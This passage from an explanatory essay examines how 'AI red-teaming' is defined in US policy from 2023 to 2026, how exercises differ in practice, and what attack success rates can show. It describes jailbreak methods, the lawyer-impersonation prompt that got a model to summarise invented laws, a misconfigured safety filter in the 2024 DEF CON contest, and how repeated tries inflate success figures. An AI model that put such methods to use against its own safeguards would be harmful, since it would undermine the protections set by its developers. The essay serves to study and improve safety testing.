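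The choice of targets matters because a system can look fair if nobody told the team to look for discrimination. The make-up of the team also matters, since engineers from a competitor, academics, and advocates for underserved patients would probably each look for different faults in a healthcare chatbot. Judging whether an attack succeeded is sometimes easy, as everyone would agree that revealing someone's social security number is a failure. It is much harder to decide whether a bioweapon recipe would work, or how long a team must keep trying before it can call an attack unsuccessful.

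They concluded that loosely defined tests let companies certify their own products and control access to the means of holding them accountable. They wanted companies to explain these choices openly, with independent oversight and, in some cases, democratic input.

A stricter definition wouldn't have achieved most of this. If section 3(d) had required adversarial methods, the bias audit would not have qualified as red-teaming, but the developer would still have picked the jailbreak testers, set their targets and judged their results. Fazelpour and colleagues also saw a drawback in too much precision. A red team with a rigid list of targets may miss unanticipated risks, and finding those is one of the main reasons to have a red team.

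CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* defends some looseness in the term, arguing that ambiguity is to be expected while the methods are still new and that terms borrowed from cybersecurity and software testing don't map perfectly onto AI. Even what it means to "break" a model depends on the context. If the 2023 order had defined red-teaming as people typing prompts into a chatbot, developers could have left out tests in which one AI system attacks another, or tests of models that operate software by themselves.

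This is a good reason to leave the method open, but not everything else. A rule can let testers use any technique and still state which harms they must look for, what sort of attacker they should have in mind, and what they must report. The interim list stated the harms and partly specified the attacker, since its item on biological weapons named non-state actors. Participants in a CSET workshop also generally agreed that AI red-teaming involves adversarial methods, so there was apparently enough agreement for a somewhat narrower definition than the one in the order.

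### From red-teaming to benchmarks and audits

In March 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, published a *Glossary of Terms* with a report on AI accountability. Its entry for "Red-Teaming" repeats the definition in section 3(d) almost word for word, including its hedges.

The same words cover less in the glossary, however, because it defines an "AI system" as one that generates outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. An office network doesn't do that, so the developer's intrusion test would be even harder to fit under the definition.

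The glossary also uses "AI audit" only for independent evaluations against transparent criteria. A search for bias by the developer's own statisticians would therefore be red-teaming but not an audit, though the same work by an outside firm could be both. The NTIA acknowledged that defining terms in AI policy was "ongoing and fluid".

Federal agencies reported on 26 July 2024 that they had completed all the order's 270-day actions on schedule, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024). NIST's red-teaming guidelines were among the work due by then. Apple also joined the 15 companies that had made the voluntary commitments in 2023.

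The order lasted less than 15 months. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which also revoked 77 other presidential actions. Section 3(d) had defined the term only "for purposes of this order", so the definition lost its legal role when the order and its reporting duty ended.

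Guidance that agencies had already published didn't automatically lapse. Three days later, Trump signed another order telling officials to review everything agencies had done under the Biden order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy of American dominance in AI (Federal Register, 2025). This order doesn't use the term "red-teaming".

Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, does not use the term "red-teaming", although it covers testing of powerful models. It calls for "a classified benchmarking process" to assess models' ability to carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release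 it to other trusted partners. The order explicitly bars reading these provisions as authority for mandatory licensing.

CIO Dive called the order a "striking about-face" for an administration that had scrapped the earlier reporting requirement as too burdensome. The news site attributed the reversal to Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a then-unreleased model whose ability to find software vulnerabilities had alarmed officials. After executives and some of his advisers objected, Trump had refused to sign a version of the order with a review period of up to 90 days.

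The work changed along with the word. A benchmark is normally a fixed set of tasks with a score, which makes it easier to compare models, whereas a red team searches for faults that nobody has listed yet. The 2026 order is also much narrower. Of the four subjects on the 2023 interim list, it clearly keeps only hacking, and none of the developer's three filings would satisfy it. The order settles who decides what counts as a dangerous result, one of the questions Fazelpour and colleagues had asked. But they had also wanted more openness, and the process is classified, so outsiders can't check how the agency decides.

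In September 2026 the White House returned to voluntary promises. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA had agreed to four layers of control over their most advanced models. They would monitor the models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator to assess them, and have a board committee oversee the process. Mascellino's account doesn't mention red-teaming. The accord creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

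*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to hire the external auditors by 31 December and have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. Until the standards exist, "audit" is vague in the same way Ji found "red-teaming" to be. An external audit of a company's controls could consist of reading its policies, trying to jailbreak its model, or trying to steal the model's weights.

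## What red-teamers do and what their results can show

Ji published her explainer on 24 October 2023, according to CSET. At the time, she had little evidence beyond a few companies' own accounts that companies meant different things by red-teaming. Researchers have since compared published exercises and interviewed red-teamers. They have also examined what a red team's results can prove, which matters under any definition of the term.

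### Six exercises and 104 papers

In their 2024 survey, Feffer and colleagues examined six exercises: Microsoft's on Bing Chat, OpenAI's on GPT-4, DeepMind's on its Gopher model, two of Anthropic's on versions of Claude, and the 2023 DEF CON contest. They found the six through reports and news stories, so the sample covers only what organisations chose to make public.

The exercises had little in common. Some organisations ran a single round of tests, while others used early results to decide what to test next. Some looked for a specific danger, such as a national security risk, but more looked for "harmful" behaviour in general. The testers were experts, crowdworkers, conference visitors or other language models. Crowdworkers and visitors spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, whereas two companies reported red-teaming for six or seven months before release.

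These choices affected what the testers found. Testers with less than an hour tended to return to harms that were easy to produce, so harder ones may have gone untested. The organisations published examples of the harmful output in only three of the six cases. Every exercise uncovered problems, but none led to a decision not to release the model. The companies proposed or adopted fixes, but often gave too little detail for outsiders to judge whether they worked.

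Feffer and colleagues also reviewed 104 research papers. In 69, the researchers studied only risks that people disagree about, such as hate speech, and in 19 they studied only risks that nearly everyone would call unacceptable, such as leaks of private data. Some researchers assumed that an attacker could only type prompts, and others that an attacker could poison the training data. The review included papers on jailbreaking that resembled red-teaming in spirit, so it is better evidence about the variety of methods than about how people use the term.

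The survey is best known for the charge of "security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without making them much safer. The charge applies only to people who present red-teaming as an answer to every possible risk, and the survey accepts that companies may use red-teaming effectively in private. Comments that companies sent to NIST support Ji more directly, since even firms with red-teaming experience asked for concrete guidance.

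### Interviews with red-teamers

Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China, whose definitions of red-teaming varied by employer. Workers at outsourcing firms described simulating hackers to find flaws in networks and systems. A man at a technology company said he was there to test the systems and their users, not to steal information. Others compared the job to content moderation. One outside expert received a list of 4,000 to 5,000 sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether a government chatbot would repeat them.

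Many of the red-teamers also worked under pressure not to find too much. Eleven described testing that began only after developers had built the software, when fixing a deep flaw would be expensive. One man's boss hinted on the fifth day of a test that the team should let the defenders win. After another team got into a weather prediction system and paused its sensors, the company's leaders ordered the attacks to stop. A good result at either company would have depended as much on its managers as on its software.

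For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who create or reuse collections of attack prompts. Fifteen were PhD students and only three came from industry. Twenty saw red-teaming as searching the huge space of possible prompts for ones that work, and the other two saw it as detecting inappropriate content. Nineteen tested only single prompts, although a model that refuses a blunt request may comply after a longer conversation.

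It was often hard to tell whether an attack had worked. A model might refuse at first and then give a harmful answer in the same reply, or it might give bomb-making instructions that were entirely made up. One participant couldn't decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law in his home country differed from the law where he worked.

Neither study can show how common security testing is. Ren and colleagues excluded two people who red-teamed AI for textile manufacturing because their work didn't concern harm to users. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues screened out projects on security exploits. The researchers still found a lot of variation, which strengthens Ji's claim that practice differs but can't confirm her claim that the term has narrowed to prompting.

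Ji has since done interviews of her own with Colin Shea-Blymyer, a colleague at CSET. Ji and Shea-Blymyer, in *Improving AI Red-Teaming by Systematizing Red-Teaming Reports*, which they presented at DEF CON in 2026, drew on 17 practitioners. They found that the tester's organisation and the threat model did most to shape an exercise. The practitioners agreed that a report should include four things:

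- the threat model
- details of the method
- the harms that testers elicited
- information that developers can act on to reduce those harms

This remedy differs from the shared definition that Ji wanted in 2023 and is probably easier to achieve. A reader with these four pieces of information could tell a keyword check from a simulated break-in even if both teams called their work red-teaming.

### The 2024 DEF CON contest

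CSET's view of the term had already shifted by then. After the 2024 conference, CSET (2024) reported that "AI red-teaming" had widely become shorthand for prompt-based adversarial testing, and that people implicitly put attacks on the model and its surrounding software in another category. Ji had objected to the narrow meaning a year earlier. CSET now largely accepted that people used the term this way, but insisted that the two kinds of testing need different environments and expertise, and that neither can replace the other. Its evidence came from talks and conversations at a single conference, so the findings may not hold for the whole industry.

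That year's contest was also more demanding than the one in 2023. Participants tested a single model, OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, with a separate model, WildGuard, acting as a filter. To win money, they had to find a flaw, which the organisers defined as behaviour that significantly violated the model card. A model card states what a model is for, how it should behave and what its limits are.

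One bad reply was usually not enough to show that the card was wrong. The card stated, for example, that the model would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups, so some failures were consistent with it. Suppose a participant asked 100 such questions and the model answered 10. If each question had an independent 5% chance of getting an answer, 10 or more answers would occur only about 3% of the time, so the participant would have fairly good evidence against that claim.

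*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a red-teaming event with 495 participants and 200 flaw reports. The judges paid out $7,400 of a possible $10,000. They returned most reports at the first stage of review, most often because the participant had shown one instance of a known problem rather than a systematic flaw. During the first day, the judges began paying $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for a systematic failure. Participants then submitted so many one-off jailbreaks that the judges stopped paying for them by the end of the day.

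Shea-Blymyer won the prize for the best single submission, as he recounted for CSET. He began with a jailbreak, then realised that his real target was the model card. He posed as a lawyer and asked for help with laws that didn't exist, such as an "AI Sanitation Bill" in Nevada, which the model summarised. After he wrote 20 such prompts, the organisers added a warning to the card that the model might accidentally give professional advice.

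A real lawyer could trigger the same failure by mistake, and McGregor and colleagues cite two incidents in which lawyers filed briefs containing cases that a language model had invented. The contest therefore partly tested a developer's claims, which doesn't require a malicious attacker. The results are also weak evidence of how OLMo compares with other models, because the organisers deliberately made the card's claims too ambitious to meet.

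### CSET's four problems

CSET (2025) based its next analysis on a workshop held in December 2024, and grouped the problems under measurement, scope, transparency and incentives.

It warned that people hear "we will red-team this model for safety" as a promise that the model will be safe. It recommended testing a model with and without guardrails to show what the guardrails contribute. It also suggested comparing the prompts needed to get past the guardrails on different versions of a model by measuring their edit distance, the number of changes that turn one text into another.

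Most exercises have a narrow scope, covering one model in isolation at one moment. In the 2024 contest, for example, the judges discovered while processing reports that WildGuard was set up more permissively than they had expected. When it detected a harmful request, it prompted OLMo to refuse rather than blocking the reply itself, and OLMo didn't always refuse. A test of either model alone could have missed this. CSET recommended testing whole systems, repeating the tests regularly, and releasing products to small groups of users first.

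Companies keep their methods private for understandable reasons, including the risk of helping attackers. CSET still wanted them to disclose enough for outsiders to assess an exercise, and it wanted a body such as NIST to collect best practices. It was less certain about incentives. Making developers liable for harm might lead them to test more thoroughly, but the harm from a chatbot's output is hard to quantify, and liability wouldn't necessarily make companies more open. Rules about specific harms, such as harms to children, might be easier to pass.

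The workshop's general view was that red-teaming is adversarial. According to a footnote in the same analysis, some red-teamers and researchers deny that it always is, because the word now covers safety tests in which nobody imitates an adversary. If they are right, emulating a real attack has become optional in practice, as it already is in the executive order.

### What a clean result shows

Red-teaming can show that a system has a weakness, but it can't show that the system has none. If a tester gets a bank's chatbot to reveal another customer's balance, the flaw is real, however the tester found it. If the tester fails, that shows only that the attacks they tried didn't work.

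Suppose testers make 300 attempts to get a balance through role-play, and all of them fail. If the attempts are independent and each has the same chance p of succeeding, the chance that all 300 fail is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. When p is 1%, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. It would be even lower for a higher p, so the testers can put a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the success rate.

The bound still allows a success rate just under 1%, which would mean almost 10,000 leaks in a million attempts. The assumption of independence is also generous, because 300 rewordings of the same role-play may amount to far fewer than 300 separate tests. The bound applies only to that kind of trial. It doesn't cover a request in another language, a break-in to the database or poisoned loan data, and a determined attacker will look for something the testers didn't think of.

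An attack's reported success rate also depends on how many tries are counted. The 63% chance, mentioned earlier, that a 1-in-100 attack works at least once in 100 tries is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, which assumes that the tries are independent. One tester could therefore report a 1% success rate per try and another a 63% success rate over 100 tries for the same attack on the same chatbot.

### When attack success rates can be compared

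An attack success rate is the share of attempts in a test that produce the unwanted behaviour. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that researchers often calculate a different rate, the share of harmful requests for which at least one attempt worked. They argue that two rates are comparable only if they estimate the same sort of quantity and both measure it accurately.

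Chouldechova and colleagues' main example is a study that reported a success rate of 89% for a new jailbreaking method and 31% for a rival, both against the same version of Meta's Llama 2 model. The new method got 392 tries at each request and the rival got one. With 392 independent tries, an attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. The new method may still have been better, but these numbers can't show it. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to judging a medical treatment by comparing two-year survival with three-year survival.

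They also sent harmful requests to a Llama 2 model without any jailbreak, 50 times each, with its replies set to be highly random, and got at least one success for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreaking methods scored 88% against the same model. The two teams judged success differently, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but the small gap suggests that much of a sophisticated method's apparent success can come from repetition.

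To predict what a patient attacker could do, a tester needs to know how success varies between prompts, as well as the average rate per try. The 63% figure holds if every prompt has a 1% chance of working on each try. If one prompt in 100 always works and the other 99 never do, the average is still 1%, but repeating each prompt 100 times will succeed for only 1% of them.

Red-teaming results can also be inaccurate, because software often decides which replies count as successful attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a case in which two systems both fail 50% of the time and an automated judge classifies 80% of each system's replies correctly. If the judge wrongly flags more replies from one system than the other, it can report failure rates of 46% and 60% even though the true rates are the same. CSET reviewed 23 red-teaming resources and found that more than half of the tools that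 run tests use AI judges, but the documentation doesn't discuss how reliable those judges are.

The instructions that testers receive can also change the result. Feffer, Qian and colleagues reviewed 228 exercises and methods for *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) and found that instructions varied along thirteen dimensions, including length and how precisely they named a risk. They then gave 45 versions of the instructions to the same attacking model and launched 22,500 attacks on five target models. Very broad and very specific descriptions of the risk both produced more successful attacks than descriptions in between. Attacks also succeeded more often when the instructions included examples, and less often when they defined harm explicitly.

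The result for specificity is better supported because the researchers varied specificity directly, whereas the examples and definitions came with five existing templates that also differed in other ways. The attackers were language models, and people might respond to instructions differently. But automated attackers are becoming more important, and somebody still has to tell them what to look for. CSET's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026) notes Ji's comments to MIT Technology Review on one such model, which OpenAI built to find weaknesses in other models.

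Feffer and colleagues conclude that nobody can interpret red-teaming results reported without the testers' instructions. That is true of a success rate, but too strong for a single confirmed fault. A bank doesn't need those instructions to know that leaking a customer's balance is a problem.

### A seal of approval

After attending the 2023 contest, researchers from the nonprofit Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance warned against treating red-teaming as a "seal of approval". In *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*, Friedler, Singh and colleagues argue that it works best when everyone can agree on what counts as a flaw, outsiders have access to the system, and the organisation has set aside resources to fix what the testers find. They say it works badly for contested ideas such as fairness, and they recommend using it alongside impact assessments, external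 audits and public consultation.

The best reply is that red-teaming still finds faults other tests miss. In all six exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied in 2024, it revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have overlooked. Chouldechova and colleagues likewise exempt red-teaming from their criticism when testers use it as an "existence proof" rather than to measure anything. This is a good reason to do red-teaming, but it doesn't address the warning, which is about what a company may claim when its red team finds little. The six cases may also make red-teaming look more productive than it usually is, since companies have less reason to publicise exercises that found nothing new.
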